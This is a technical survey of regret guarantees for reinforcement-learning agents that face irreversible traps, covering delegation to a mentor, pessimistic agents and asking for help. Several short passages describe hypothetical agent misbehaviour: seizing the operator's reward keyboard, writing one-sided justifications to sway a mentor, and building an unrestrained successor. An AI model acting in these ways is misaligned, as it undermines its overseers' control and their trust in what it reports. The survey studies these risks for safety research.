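*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) splits regret against a mentor into two parts. Action-based regret is the loss from taking the agent's actions instead of the mentor's in the states the agent visits. State-based regret is the loss from being in worse states than the mentor, assuming the mentor's actions in both cases. If the mentor always takes a, the agent in the table has an action-based regret of 1 and a state-based regret of 999.

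Discounting can also hide a trap, even if the agent knows the true environment. Suppose one action gives a reward of 0.5 per step forever, and another gives 1 per step for ten steps and nothing afterwards. With a discount factor of 0.9, the second has a normalized value of 0.65, compared with 0.5 for the first. The optimal discounted policy therefore takes the second action, and its total reward over 1,000 steps is 10 instead of 500.

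### Why thorough exploration ends in destruction

In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Michael Cohen, Elliot Catt and Marcus Hutter proved that even a requirement as weak as asymptotic optimality is dangerous. They showed that if an agent is strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments, then any given event, such as the agent's destruction, either happens or becomes inaccessible with probability one.

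The theorem requires that the true environment contain no "heaven", meaning that no course of action has a value approaching 1. Single rewards of 1 may still occur infinitely often. An event stays accessible if some recognisable situation keeps recurring in which following a computable policy for a fixed number of steps would cause the event with at least some fixed probability ε. Cohen, Catt and Hutter call an agent incapacitated if its own destruction has become inaccessible. They grant that the word doesn't suit a chess program, which may never have been able to destroy itself. But a person or an autopilot would have to lose much of its normal ability before it could no longer do so.

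The proof first shows that the agent must try everything. Suppose it keeps coming across a certain button but presses it only five times. Some other computable environment behaves exactly like the true one until the sixth press, then gives a reward of 1 forever. The agent receives the same data in both environments and never presses the button again in either. In the second environment, the best attainable value is 1 every time the agent comes across the button. The agent's value stays below 1 by a fixed margin, because the true environment has no heaven. The agent is therefore not asymptotically optimal in the second environment, which contradicts the assumption. An induction extends the argument to courses of action with several steps.

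Thus, if destruction stays accessible, the agent will infinitely often follow a policy that could destroy it. Its chance of surviving n separate attempts is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which tends to zero as n grows. With ε at 0.1 percent, this bound falls below 1 percent after 4,603 attempts.

A similar theorem holds for weakly asymptotically optimal agents. Destruction may remain accessible to them, but not from any situation in which they spend a lasting positive share of their time. Thompson sampling and Inq try everything even in environments that contain a heaven. In simulations on a 100-cell grid, each cell had a 20 percent chance of containing a trap that gave a reward of −30 forever. Both agents kept exploring until they fell into a trap. An agent that left its exploration to a trap-avoiding mentor did better.

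The theorem gives no estimate of how long destruction takes. Its result also depends on the breadth of the class, since the agent has to do well even in a world where the sixth press of a harmful button leads to paradise. A designer can exclude such worlds only by claiming to know something about the dangers in advance. One of the authors recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tried, although he might have been missing a great opportunity. The authors likewise find it reasonable that AIXI may stop exploring, which looked like a defect under a dogmatic prior.

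### What a guarantee can rely on instead

Plaut and colleagues sort the assumptions that make guarantees possible into prior knowledge, recoverable errors and outside help.

In Kosoy's example, an agent that already knows b is dangerous can exclude the second environment and lose nothing. More often, the designer knows a safe policy for the agent to fall back on. In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026), the agent switches to such a policy when it can't safely carry out its own plan, and its total regret grows more slowly than the number of episodes. This works only if the fallback is safe in every situation where the agent might need it.

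Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, point out that guarantees that rely on a safe fallback generally also need a limit on the harm from a single step and a known safety margin. Suppose the expected harm may not exceed 10 units a day, the fallback causes 6, and the worst action causes 46. The agent can then explore freely on 10 percent of days. That share falls to about four days in a million if the worst action causes a million units of harm, and to zero if the harm has no limit.

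A safe option does not by itself guarantee low regret. In Liaw and Plaut's model, the agent can abstain, for a reward of 0, or commit to an existing policy that works well on familiar inputs. Suppose all 1,000 inputs are so unfamiliar that committing might give a reward of either 1 every time or −999 every time. An agent that commits even once may lose 999, and one that never commits may miss a total reward of 1,000. The agent cannot learn which case is true by abstaining, so its expected regret is at least about 500 in one of them.

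An agent can explore freely without large losses if it can recover from its mistakes. If the second state in Kosoy's example released the agent after ten steps, the agent would lose about ten rewards by guessing wrong. Arora and colleagues prove a similar result for adversaries that react only to the learner's current action and its last m actions. Their method repeats each action for a block of steps, so choices made before a block affect only its first m steps. With a fixed number of actions, policy regret over T steps then grows as T^(2/3), while standard regret grows as √T. Over a million steps, these are 10,000 and 1,000, ignoring constants. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) makes the same limited-memory assumption about opponents that react to a learner's recent policies.

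The world must allow the agent to recover from its mistakes, and soon enough to matter within the horizon. Designers can sometimes arrange this for a while. Cohen, Catt and Hutter compare it to how parents try to keep a child's surroundings safe enough that she might break an arm but not her neck. A simulator can also let the agent recover from mistakes, but Kosoy warns that it may lack the intricacies of the physical world.

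In Kosoy's example, the agent has no regret if it asks a mentor once and copies the mentor's action, provided the mentor never enters a trap. The mentor must be available before the dangerous step and must know which actions are safe, and the agent must recognise when to ask. To learn more than how to stay safe, the agent also needs a mentor who at least sometimes acts well.

### Questions to ask about a guarantee

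- What is the regret of an agent that enters a trap at the first step? If it does not grow with the horizon, the guarantee does not cover traps.
- Does the theorem mention episodes, resets, ergodicity, communicating states, a finite diameter or an opponent with limited memory? If so, it probably relies on recoverability. Find out how long recovery would take in the intended application.
- Does the hypothesis class contain both of Kosoy's environments? If it does, and the agent has no help, low regret from the first step is impossible, so the theorem needs another assumption. If the class contains only one of them, ask what evidence ruled out the other.
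- Can the agent abstain, fall back on another policy or query a mentor? Check what the theorem assumes about the results of doing so, especially in situations nobody has seen before.
- How much can a single step cost? With unbounded losses, one mistake can do as much damage as a trap, even if the agent returns to a good state immediately afterwards.
- Does the policy depend on the horizon? With a fixed one-in-a-thousand chance of losing everything at the start, the expected loss is 1,000 rewards over a million steps and a million over a billion. Kosoy's algorithm avoids this growth by adjusting its parameters to the discount factor, so its guarantee does not carry over to an agent that keeps the same settings for a much longer horizon.

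## Delegating uncertain actions to a mentor

A mentor who knows which actions are safe can keep an agent out of traps, but an agent that defers to the mentor at every step never does better than the mentor. Kosoy's delegative reinforcement learning algorithm decides when to defer. The agent takes an action itself only when it is sure that the mentor would sometimes take it, and otherwise lets the mentor act. Over a long enough horizon, the agent gets nearly as much reward as the best policy, even if the mentor gets much less.

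### When the agent delegates

If the agent delegates, the mentor's action affects the world just as the agent's own would, and the agent sees both the action and the new state. The environment is a Markov decision process with finitely many states, and the agent knows the reward for each state.

Each of the N hypotheses has two parts. One gives the probabilities of moving between states, and the other gives the probability that the mentor would take each action in each state. All hypotheses start with a weight of 1/N. The designer chooses an interval length T and a threshold η, and the agent runs this loop:

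1. At the start of each interval of T steps, draw a hypothesis according to the current weights, as in Thompson sampling.
2. At each step, find the action that is best in the long run under the drawn hypothesis.
3. Delegate if any hypothesis that still has weight gives the mentor zero probability of taking this action in the current state. Otherwise, take the action.
4. Update the weights by Bayes' rule, using the new state and, after a delegation, the mentor's action.
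5. Discard every hypothesis whose weight has fallen below η, and rescale the others.

If the agent discards the drawn hypothesis in the middle of an interval, then until the interval ends it takes only actions that the mentor might take under every remaining hypothesis. If there is no such action, it delegates to the mentor.

Suppose one of three actions leads into a trap, one gives a reward of 0 for that step, and one gives a reward of 1. The agent doesn't know which is which, so it has six hypotheses. Under each, the mentor never takes the trap action and chooses between the other two by tossing a coin. At first, each action is the trap under two hypotheses, so the agent delegates. If the mentor takes the action with reward 1, two hypotheses remain. They differ on which action is the trap, but under both the mentor sometimes takes the rewarding action, so the agent takes it from then on.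 If the mentor instead takes the action with reward 0, the agent still can't tell the rewarding action from the trap, so it delegates again.

On average, an agent that draws a new hypothesis at every step delegates twice and loses one unit of reward. Over 1,000 steps it earns about 999, whereas the mentor would earn about 500 alone. The agent learns which actions are safe from the mentor's choices, and which of those is best from the results. It can take an action in a state where it hasn't seen the mentor take it, as long as the remaining hypotheses agree that the mentor might.

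### The sane mentor

Kosoy calls a mentor ε-sane if two conditions hold in every state:

- The mentor never takes an action that leads into a trap.
- With a probability above ε, the mentor takes some action that is optimal for every discount factor close enough to 1.

The first condition makes the agent's safety check work. While the true hypothesis still has weight, the agent delegates whenever it would otherwise enter a trap, and the mentor doesn't enter one. The second condition gives the agent a chance to see that the best action is safe.

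A sane mentor can still perform very poorly. If none of ten slot machines is a trap, a mentor who picks one at random is ε-sane for any ε below 0.1. If one machine pays 1 each time and the others pay nothing, this mentor earns 0.1 per step on average, and so does an agent that always delegates.

### The regret bound

Kosoy measures regret on a scale from 0 to 1, as the difference between the normalised discounted values of the best policy and the agent's. The theorem limits the average regret over the N hypotheses:

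average regret ≤ C · [ηN + s/T + √((1−γ) · T · ln N/η) + (1−γ) · T · ln N · (1/ε + A)/η²].

Here γ is the discount factor, A is the number of actions, and C is a constant whose value Kosoy doesn't state. The span term s is roughly the number of rewards that a recoverable mistake can cost, averaged over the hypotheses. A lower threshold reduces the first term but raises the last two, and a longer interval reduces the second term but also raises the last two. All four terms shrink at the same rate if η falls in proportion to (1−γ)^(1/4) and T grows in proportion to (1−γ)^(−1/4). With suitable constants, and for γ close enough to 1, the regret under each single hypothesis is then below

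C · [N⁶ · ln N · (1/ε + A) · (s + 1) · (1−γ)]^(1/4).

With two hypotheses, two actions, ε = 0.5 and s = 1, the factors in front of (1−γ) multiply to 64 · 0.693 · 4 · 2, or about 355. If C is 1, a regret below 0.1 requires 1−γ to be below 0.0001/355, which corresponds to a horizon, 1/(1−γ), of about 3.5 million steps. The table shows how this horizon changes with the size of the problem.

| Hypotheses | Actions | ε | Horizon for regret below 0.1 |
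|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 3.5 million |
| 2 | 10 | 0.5 | 11 million |
| 2 | 2 | 0.01 | 90 million |
| 10 | 2 | 0.5 | 184 billion |

The required horizon depends most on the number of hypotheses. Going from 2 to 10 equally weighted hypotheses raises the passive bound only from 0.7 to 2.3 nats, but it multiplies the horizon required here by about 52,000. Halving the regret requires a horizon 16 times as long.

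A second inequality limits the number of delegations over the agent's entire future. In the first example, again with C set to 1, the probability of more than K delegations is at most 0.1 + 264/K. The probability of more than 2,640 delegations, which is less than 0.1 percent of the horizon, is therefore at most 20 percent. If the horizon becomes 10,000 times as long, the 264 grows only tenfold.

An agent with a regret of 0.1 can still be unsafe, because a 10 percent chance of entering a trap at the first step, with no other losses, gives the same regret. Some risk of this kind remains because the agent may discard the true hypothesis. In the first example, a threshold of 2.5 percent and intervals of 40 steps roughly balance the terms. With these settings, the probability that the agent discards the true hypothesis is up to 2.5 percent, averaged over the two hypotheses, and the safety check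 no longer protects the agent after that.

### Outline of the proof

Kosoy first analyses an imaginary version of the problem, in which a signal reveals the true hypothesis whenever that hypothesis's weight would fall below η. In this version, the agent never discards the true hypothesis and never enters a trap, so it can recover from every mistake.

The next step limits the number of delegations. Suppose the agent delegates because the drawn hypothesis recommends an action that the mentor would never take under another hypothesis, and both hypotheses have a weight of at least η. Under the drawn hypothesis, the mentor takes the action with a probability above ε, so the mentor's choice is evidence for one hypothesis or the other. Kosoy shows that the expected information gain is at least of order η · ε nats. With N equally weighted hypotheses, the agent starts with ln N nats of uncertainty,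 which is also the passive bound, so it can delegate only about ln N/(η · ε) times in expectation. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor*, an earlier essay (Kosoy, 2017), gives this limit with explicit constants. For the example with two hypotheses, the limit is about 124 delegations.

The regret in the imaginary version has three sources, which correspond to the last three terms of the theorem:

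- The agent may end an interval in a worse state than the best policy would. This costs about s rewards per interval, and the horizon contains 1/((1−γ) · T) intervals, which gives s/T after normalisation.
- The agent may follow the policy of a wrong hypothesis. If this earns less than the right policy would, the rewards are evidence about which hypothesis is true, so the ln N nats limit this loss too.
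- The mentor may act badly when the agent delegates, and the limit on delegations limits this loss.

The real problem differs from the imaginary one only if the agent discards the true hypothesis, and this possibility contributes the first term, ηN. The regret under any single hypothesis is at most N times the average regret, as in Hutter's theorem for Bayes-optimal agents.

### Earlier and later versions

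The first version, Kosoy (2017), *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave the agent a harder task, because only the mentor knows the reward and the agent has to infer it from the mentor's actions. The mentor therefore has to be nearly rational. The theorem requires β, a parameter that measures the mentor's rationality, to grow faster than t^(2/3), where t is the horizon.

The three-action example comes from the discussion of this version. For a horizon of a million steps, t^(2/3) is 10,000. A mentor with β = 10,000 takes the trap action with probability about e^(−10,000), but prefers the rewarding action to the worthless one by only about 1 percent. The agent delegates for on the order of 10,000 steps, then always takes the action the mentor took most often.

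The exponent 2/3 comes from balancing two losses. The agent acts alone only if the expected loss from some action is below a threshold of t^(−1/3)/β. Over about t steps, these losses add up to t^(2/3)/β. The agent also delegates about t^(2/3) steps, each of which adds a loss of about 1/β. Both totals go to zero only if β grows faster than t^(2/3).

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* lets the agent see the reward and requires only a sane mentor. However, the environment must be a finite Markov decision process, and the total regret over n steps grows as n^(3/4) instead of n^(2/3). Over a million steps, that is about 32,000 instead of 10,000, ignoring constants. The 2019 paper kept this rate and added the explicit dependence on N, ε, A and s.

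*Dimensional regret without resets* derives bounds that depend on how hard the hypothesis class is to learn, by several measures, rather than on the number of states and actions. The bounds apply to environments without traps, and the stated aim is to extend them to delegative reinforcement learning. An earlier bound of this kind, for deterministic environments without resets, shrinks as (1−γ)^(1/3). Ignoring constants, a regret of 0.1 requires a horizon of 1,000 steps at that rate, compared with 10,000 under Kosoy's fourth-root rate.

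#### Corrupted states

The 2017 essays also cover corrupted states, in which the reward signal or the mentor is no longer reliable, for example because somebody has hacked the reward channel or manipulated the mentor. Kosoy merges all corrupted states of each hypothesis into a single state that gives a reward of 0 forever, and then runs the usual algorithm. The agent then avoids corruption as it avoids other traps.

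This requires a mentor who, while uncorrupted, never takes an action that could lead to corruption. Every uncorrupted state must also have a nearly optimal action that is certain to avoid corruption. The hypotheses can differ on which states are corrupted, but they must assign the same reward in any state that none of them classifies as corrupted. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Kosoy was a research associate, points out in *New paper* (2019) that under such assumptions the mentor can't lead the agent into a corrupted state either. The protection from traps also covers harmful changes the agent might make to itself.

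#### Catastrophes that the mentor can't prevent

A sane mentor must already be able to avoid every catastrophe. If a catastrophe could strike at any moment, each delay risks a permanent loss, so the mentor has to take the best countermeasures immediately. *Catastrophe Mitigation Using DRL* (Kosoy, 2017) relaxes this condition by requiring the mentor to be sane only once the danger is over. Before that, the mentor may lose some long-term value.

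In a version of Kosoy's example, somebody has to enter and confirm the right 30-digit binary code to avert a catastrophe, which has a 1 in 24 million chance of striking at each step. The mentor enters and deletes digits at random but recognises the right code when it is complete. This takes on the order of a billion steps, so the catastrophe will almost certainly strike first. An agent with a short list of candidate codes enters one of them and delegates the confirmation to the mentor. Each attempt takes about 30 steps, so the chance of catastrophe during an attempt is about one in a million.

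The guarantee is much weaker than this calculation suggests. For a code of n digits and a horizon that grows as n⁶, the regret bound shrinks only as n^(−1/4). At 30 digits, with the constant set to 1, the bound is 0.43.

### Objections and Kosoy's replies

The definition of a sane mentor covers every state, including states that only the agent could bring about. For example, the agent might be halfway through building a nuclear reactor and delegate the next step to somebody who knows nothing about reactors. Critics asked why this person should be expected to avoid a disaster. Kosoy agreed that the problem is real and suggested that the mentor keep a diary of their reasoning, which would count as part of the environment. A mentor who wouldn't work on a reactor without first reading an explanation gives the agent a reason to write one. One critic replied that this amounts to requiring the agent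 to be transparent. Kosoy answered that transparency would then follow from the setup, without a separate technique.

No theorem yet supports this reply, and Kosoy considers the diary insufficient on its own. The agent could write down every supporting argument the mentor might think of for a plan and leave out all the arguments against it. Kosoy hopes to address this with a form of debate. A commenter on *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety* makes a similar objection to a later variant, which still needs people to behave well in certain ways, such as giving well-calibrated estimates of their chances of success.

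The word "never" in the first condition is also a problem, because the algorithm checks only whether the mentor's probability of taking an action is zero. If a mentor enters a trap once in a billion times, every hypothesis may give the trap action a positive probability, and the agent may take it every time. Kosoy accepts that the model is extremely simplified here and proposes a softer version that would limit how far the agent's policy can depart from the mentor's. If the mentor loses long-term value only slowly, an agent that stays close enough should also lose it slowly.

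A mentor may also be wrong about the world. *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* includes a result for mentors who are uncertain about the environment but have beliefs about it. If the agent's prior treats those beliefs as well calibrated, the agent approaches the best performance possible given them, so the mentor would see no other agent as a better choice. Both can still enter a trap that the mentor considers safe.

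The theorem in the 2017 essay covers some environments that aren't ergodic, including Kosoy's two mirrored environments, where the trap is permanent. Michael Cohen objected that the result seems to apply only to ergodic environments, because one proof leaves out states that the agent can't reach from the start. But an ergodic environment must also let the agent return to states it has left.

#### Finite hypothesis sets and finite environments

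The 2019 bound grows with the number of hypotheses N, so it gives no guarantee for an infinite class. The 2017 essays extend the result to countably infinite classes by considering more hypotheses as the horizon grows. Regret under each hypothesis still tends to zero, but there is no general rate of convergence. *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* also proves that if any method learns such a class, so does the Bayes-optimal agent under every prior that gives each hypothesis positive weight. A dogmatic prior over the class can therefore lengthen the horizon the agent needs, but can't prevent it from learning.

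The number of states doesn't appear in Kosoy's regret bound, although Plaut and colleagues write that the bound grows linearly with it. The number does have to be finite, and Kosoy gave a counterexample for environments without this restriction. In it, the agent first prepares by taking action a or b at each step, and then commits. If it commits after 1,000 steps, it receives rewards over the next 1,000 steps in proportion to how often it took the right action, which is a in one environment and b in the other.

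A single wrong choice loses only one reward, so a mentor who tosses a coin at each preparatory step and commits at the right time seems sane in both environments. The agent learns nothing from this mentor about which action is right until it has committed, which is too late. Its rewards in the two environments add up to 1,000, so it loses at least 500 in one of them. The environment's state has to include the number of preparatory steps. That number has no limit, so the environment needs infinitely many states and Kosoy's theorem doesn't apply.

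#### Computation, priors and the horizon

Plaut and colleagues also object that the agent has to compute a Bayesian posterior, which is intractable without strong assumptions. In earlier discussions, Kosoy described the work as a study of which guarantees algorithms can have, whatever their internal design. On this view, a learning algorithm's "prior" is the distribution for which it has the best regret bound, even if the algorithm never computes a posterior. The theorem might therefore be relevant to other systems, but this view doesn't supply a practical algorithm with the same guarantee.

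Kosoy ultimately wants the hypothesis class to resemble a universal prior, which would include malign hypotheses. Delegation could help with these. A malign hypothesis might predict well until it recommends an action that leads into a trap. Under the true hypothesis, the mentor would never take this action, so the agent delegates, and the mentor's choice is evidence against the malign hypothesis. But this works only if the true hypothesis still has a weight above η. If the malign hypothesis starts with a thousand times the weight of the true one, the true hypothesis has at most 0.1 percent of the total. With η set to 2.5 percent, the agent discards the true hypothesis at the first step.

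The designer must also know the horizon in advance, because the agent's settings depend on it. When a reader of the 2017 essay on the inverse variant asked about the mentor's chance of entering a trap, Kosoy replied that both the mentor and the agent become more careful as the horizon grows. In the 2019 version, only the agent's settings have to change. If the horizon in the example with two hypotheses becomes 10,000 times as long, the threshold falls from 2.5 to 0.25 percent and the interval grows from 40 to 400 steps. The theorem doesn't cover an agent that changes these settings partway through a run, so a designer who underestimates the horizon can't correct the settings later and keep the guarantee.

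## Pessimism and asking for help in unfamiliar states

Kosoy's delegative agent hands control to its mentor when a hypothesis it still considers plausible implies that the mentor would never take the planned action, but its guarantee covers only environments with finitely many states. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) removed that restriction. Its agent judges each policy by the worst result that any credible hypothesis predicts. The agent defers to a mentor when the mentor might do much better, or when every option looks worthless. The environment may depend on the whole history, and nobody has to tell the agent what counts as a catastrophe.

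### Choosing by the worst credible hypothesis

The agent has one class of hypotheses about the environment and another about the mentor's policy. Both can be countably infinite, and each must contain the truth with positive prior weight. The designer sets a number β between 0 and 1, and the agent repeats these steps:

1. Rank the environment hypotheses by posterior weight and take them from the top until their total weight exceeds β.
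2. Find each policy's lowest value under any hypothesis in this set, which is its pessimistic value. Choose the policy with the highest pessimistic value, Y.
3. Draw one environment and one mentor policy from the posterior weights, and calculate the value X of that policy in that environment.
4. Draw a positive random number Z, for example uniformly between 0 and 2. If X is greater than Y + Z, or if Y is 0, let the mentor choose this action. Otherwise, follow the chosen policy.
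5. Update the weights by Bayes' rule, using the mentor's action if there was a query.

Suppose a reservoir operator compares her usual gate setting with a new one.

| Hypothesis | Posterior weight | Value of usual setting | Value of new setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| H1 | 0.90 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| H2 | 0.07 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| H3 | 0.03 | 0.5 | 0 |

A Bayes-optimal operator expects 0.77 from the new setting and takes it. With β = 0.95, the pessimistic operator considers only H1 and H2, so the new setting's pessimistic value is 0.7 and she takes it too. With β = 0.98, she must also consider H3, which reduces that value to 0, so she keeps the usual setting. If she then draws an environment and a mentor policy that together have a value of 0.7, she queries the mentor if Z is below 0.2, which has a probability of 10 percent.

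Cohen and Hutter prove that, with probability one, the value of the agent's policy eventually at least matches the mentor's, and the probability that the agent queries the mentor tends to zero. Along the agent's path, each hypothesis either converges to the truth in its predictions or loses its weight, so the pessimistic value of the agent's own policy approaches its true value. If the mentor's policy stayed better by a fixed margin, the agent would keep handing control to the mentor, sometimes for many steps in a row, and its credible hypotheses would come to predict accurately what the mentor's policy achieves. The mentor's policy would then have the higher pessimistic value too, and the agent would switch to it.

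The queries to the mentor also protect the agent from some dogmatic priors. Suppose a hypothesis predicts zero reward for deviating from a policy. If the mentor deviates from it, the next reward disproves that prediction, because the theorem requires true rewards to stay above some positive number.

The guarantee doesn't include a convergence rate. Like asymptotic optimality, it is defined relative to the agent's own history, so protection from traps requires a separate theorem.

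### Keeping unprecedented events unlikely

Let E be an event that an action can bring about, such as the flooding of a town below the dam. Define a second environment that behaves exactly like the true environment μ until E happens, and then gives a reward of 0 forever. Leike and Hutter built their dogmatic prior in a similar way, but here the threat of zero reward protects the town by discouraging the agent from causing the flood.

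Until E happens, both environments assign the same probability to everything the agent observes, so the ratio c of their weights stays constant. If the second environment's weight is above 1 − β, the agent's set of credible hypotheses must include it. Every policy that would cause E at the next step then has a pessimistic value of 0. The agent either chooses another policy or, if every policy has a pessimistic value of 0, asks for help.

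This protection fails only if the weight of μ, and with it the weight of the second environment, falls too far. The truth's posterior weight rarely falls far below its prior weight, which limits this risk. With w as the prior weight of μ,

probability that the agent is the first to cause E ≤ (1 − β)/(c · w).

If w is 2⁻²⁰ and the check for E adds ten bits to the program, c is about 2⁻¹⁰. To keep the probability below 1 percent, 1 − β must be below about 9 × 10⁻¹². Halving w adds only 0.7 nats to the passive bound, but here it halves the largest permitted value of 1 − β. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone at first and using the resulting posterior as the new prior. If this raised the weight of μ to one half, 1 − β could be about 5 × 10⁻⁶.

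The theorem assumes that the class contains every environment computable within certain limits on time and memory, and that a program can recognise E within related limits. Nobody has to write that program or even think of E in advance. The theorem also covers actions the mentor would never take, if a program can identify them within the limits. As β approaches 1, the probability that the agent ever takes such an action tends to zero.

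However, the theorem covers only the action that completes an event. Suppose the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between heads, which gives a reward of 1, and tails, which gives 0.5. Cohen and Hutter prove that for every β the agent's long-run share of heads stays above one half. An observer who tests for a slight bias will therefore become 99 percent certain that the coin isn't fair, an event that would rarely happen if the mentor chose every action. With β close enough to 1, the mentor probably completes this event with an ordinary coin toss, after the agent's earlier choices have made it likely.

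### What pessimism costs

Any hypothesis with a posterior weight above 1 − β can rule out a policy by predicting that it will earn nothing. With β set as in the first example, a weight of 10⁻¹¹ is enough, whereas the dogmatic hypothesis that determined a Bayes-optimal agent's behaviour had a weight of 0.91. The theorem also applies to good events as well as bad ones, so an agent that won't be the first to flood the town also won't be the first to try a better flood defence, if a program can recognise that action as easily.

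An agent that only imitated the mentor could also match the mentor's performance, so the case for pessimism depends on the pessimistic agent outperforming the mentor. Cohen and Hutter argue informally that a 99 percent pessimistic agent would exploit patterns that are 99 percent likely to be real, and that people often overlook such patterns. But with β = 0.99 and the weights above, the safety bound is far greater than 1, so it guarantees nothing. Their performance argument and safety theorem therefore apply to very different values of β.

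Pessimism may have an advantage when the reward signal is ambiguous. Suppose an operator types in the agent's rewards. One hypothesis equates the reward with the typed number, another with the operator's satisfaction, and both fit the data. A Bayes-optimal agent has reason to seize the keyboard, since this would show which hypothesis is right. A pessimistic agent that considers both hypotheses values the seizure no more highly than it would under the second alone, and that value is low because the operator would not be satisfied. Cohen and Hutter present this argument as motivation, not as a result.

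The agent is also impractical to compute. For a discount factor of 0.99 and an error of 0.01, the algorithm looks 459 steps ahead and considers every possible continuation. With two actions, two observations and two rewards, there are about 10⁴¹⁴ continuations.

### Pessimism through a wider range of rewards

A later design, from *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026), makes an agent pessimistic without taking a minimum over hypotheses. The true rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's hypotheses include rewards as low as −L. The agent maximises ordinary expected value under a universal prior. Suppose it expects 0.9 from its current policy, and a new plan would yield either 1 or a permanent −L. With L = 1,000, the plan is worthwhile only if the chance of the bad outcome is below about 1 in 10,000.

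The agent hands over for one step whenever the highest value it can expect is −1 or less. If true rewards are never negative, the expected number of such steps over the agent's whole future is at most

L/(1 − γ) · ln(1/w),

where γ is the discount factor. The last factor is the passive bound. For L = 1,000, γ = 0.99 and w = 2⁻²⁰, the limit is about 1.4 million steps.

To learn what its mentors can do, the agent also sometimes follows a randomly chosen mentor. At step t it starts such a period with probability t^(−1/3), and the period lasts ln t/(6(1 − γ)) steps. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent is nearly as good as its best mentor, again measured from the agent's own history, at all but roughly T^(2/3) of the first T steps. But with γ = 0.99, the mentors would still control about 70 percent of steps around step one million, and about 4 percent around step 10¹².

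The safety result improves on the 2020 bound because it doesn't depend on the weight of the true environment. If the shortest program that recognises E has K bits, and L is at least 2^(K + C) for some unspecified constant C, the agent's own policy never causes E before a mentor does. Each additional bit in that program doubles the required L, and so doubles the limit on hand-overs.

This agent isn't computable, and it avoids beneficial novelties along with harmful ones. Ebtekar and Cohen also warn that it might build a successor that lacks its restraint, and that a mentor who took over later might be unable to stop that successor. Their guarantee relies on mentors who never cause the catastrophe, even when they inherit a situation the agent created.

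### When one bad round ends everything

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) takes a different approach that needs no model of the environment. In each round the agent sees an input and either acts on its own or asks a mentor and copies the mentor's action. The payoff is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened yet, so the product of all payoffs is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in every round. The agent never observes payoffs, since in practice people see whether a disaster happened but not how likely it was.

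Regret is the mentor's product minus the agent's, and the aim is for it to tend to zero as the number of rounds T grows. Ordinary regret bounds are much too weak to guarantee this. If the average loss per round shrinks as 1/√T, it is 0.001 after a million rounds, and the agent's probability of having survived them all is about e^(−1000).

Learning from advice about other inputs requires an assumption that Plaut and colleagues call local generalization. If the agent responds to input x with the action the mentor would take for input x′, the payoff differs from that of the mentor's action for x by at most L times the distance between x and x′. (This L is unrelated to the reward of −L above.) For example, advice about a 3 mm spot on an X-ray should be nearly as good for a 3.1 mm spot. If the risk jumps at exactly 3 mm, a representation that records only size violates the assumption, and a better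 one would place the two spots far apart.

This assumption is not enough, because for any algorithm whose share of queries tends to zero, the worst-case regret tends to 1, even if the mentor is certain to avoid catastrophe and the agent knows L and every input in advance. The proof divides the inputs between 0 and 1 into many equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other is slightly risky, with the highest risk in the middle of the section. Both actions have a payoff of 1 at the section boundaries, so which action is safe can change from one section to the next without violating local generalization.

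With L = 1, a million rounds, 10,000 sections and 1,000 queries, the agent has no information about at least 9,000 sections. It guesses wrong in about 450,000 rounds, each with an average risk of 1 in 40,000, so its chance of survival is about 1 in 77,000.

The positive result requires a mentor policy from a known class that is learnable in the ordinary sense, where mistakes have no lasting effects. Plaut and colleagues give two sufficient conditions for a choice between two actions, and extend the result to more actions:

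- The class has a finite Littlestone dimension. This is the number of mistakes that an adversary can force on the best deterministic learner when some policy in the class is always right.
- The class has a finite VC dimension, which is the largest number of inputs on which its policies can produce every combination of actions. In addition, the adversary may choose only a distribution for each input, and this distribution must not concentrate too heavily on a few inputs.

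Policies that switch from one action to the other at a threshold between 0 and 1 satisfy only the second condition. An adversary who chooses inputs exactly can always place the next one where the learner is still unsure.

For n-dimensional inputs, the regret then shrinks roughly as T^(−1/(2n+1)) and the share of queries as T^(−1/(4n+2)). After a million rounds in one dimension, these factors are 0.01 and 0.1. The paper left open whether an agent could also earn high reward in an environment where its actions determine later states.

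### Three reductions

Plaut and colleagues answered that question in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*. The environment is a Markov decision process that may have infinitely many states and irreversible transitions, and the agent never returns to the start. The proof uses three reductions to turn an ordinary learner into an agent for this setting.

Suppose, for example, that states are numbers between 0 and 1 and there are two actions. The mentor follows one of a million candidate policies, L is 0.1, and the agent acts for a million steps.

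An ordinary learner starts with equal weight on each of a million candidate policies. At each step, it chooses an action with probability proportional to the total weight of the policies that recommend it. It is then told the mentor's action and reduces the weight of each wrong policy by a factor of e. Its expected number of mistakes is at most 1.58 · ln(1,000,000), or about 22, which is 1.58 times the passive bound for a prior weight of one in a million.

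In the first reduction, the learner asks for help only at random steps. With k expected queries in T steps, the limit on mistakes rises by a factor of T/k. In one dimension, Plaut and colleagues set k to T^(3/4), which is about 31,600 when T is one million. A limit of 22 mistakes on the queried steps then becomes a limit of about 690 overall.

The second reduction keeps the loss from each mistake small. The learner proposes an action, and the agent looks for a stored state within distance ε of the current one in which the mentor took that action. If it finds one, it follows the proposal. Otherwise it asks the mentor, takes the mentor's action, and stores the state with the answer. The agent always asks at the first step because nothing is stored yet.

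A nearby state in which the mentor took a different action doesn't count. By local generalization, a wrong proposal that passes this test causes a loss of at most L · ε. In the example, ε is 0.001, so a mistake adds at most 0.0001 to the chance of catastrophe, and all 690 mistakes together add at most about 7 percentage points. If the agent queries in two states despite proposing correctly, and the mentor action is the same in both, the states must lie more than ε apart. About 1,000 such states fit per action, which limits the number of extra queries. The total is about 34,000 queries, or 3.4 percent of steps.

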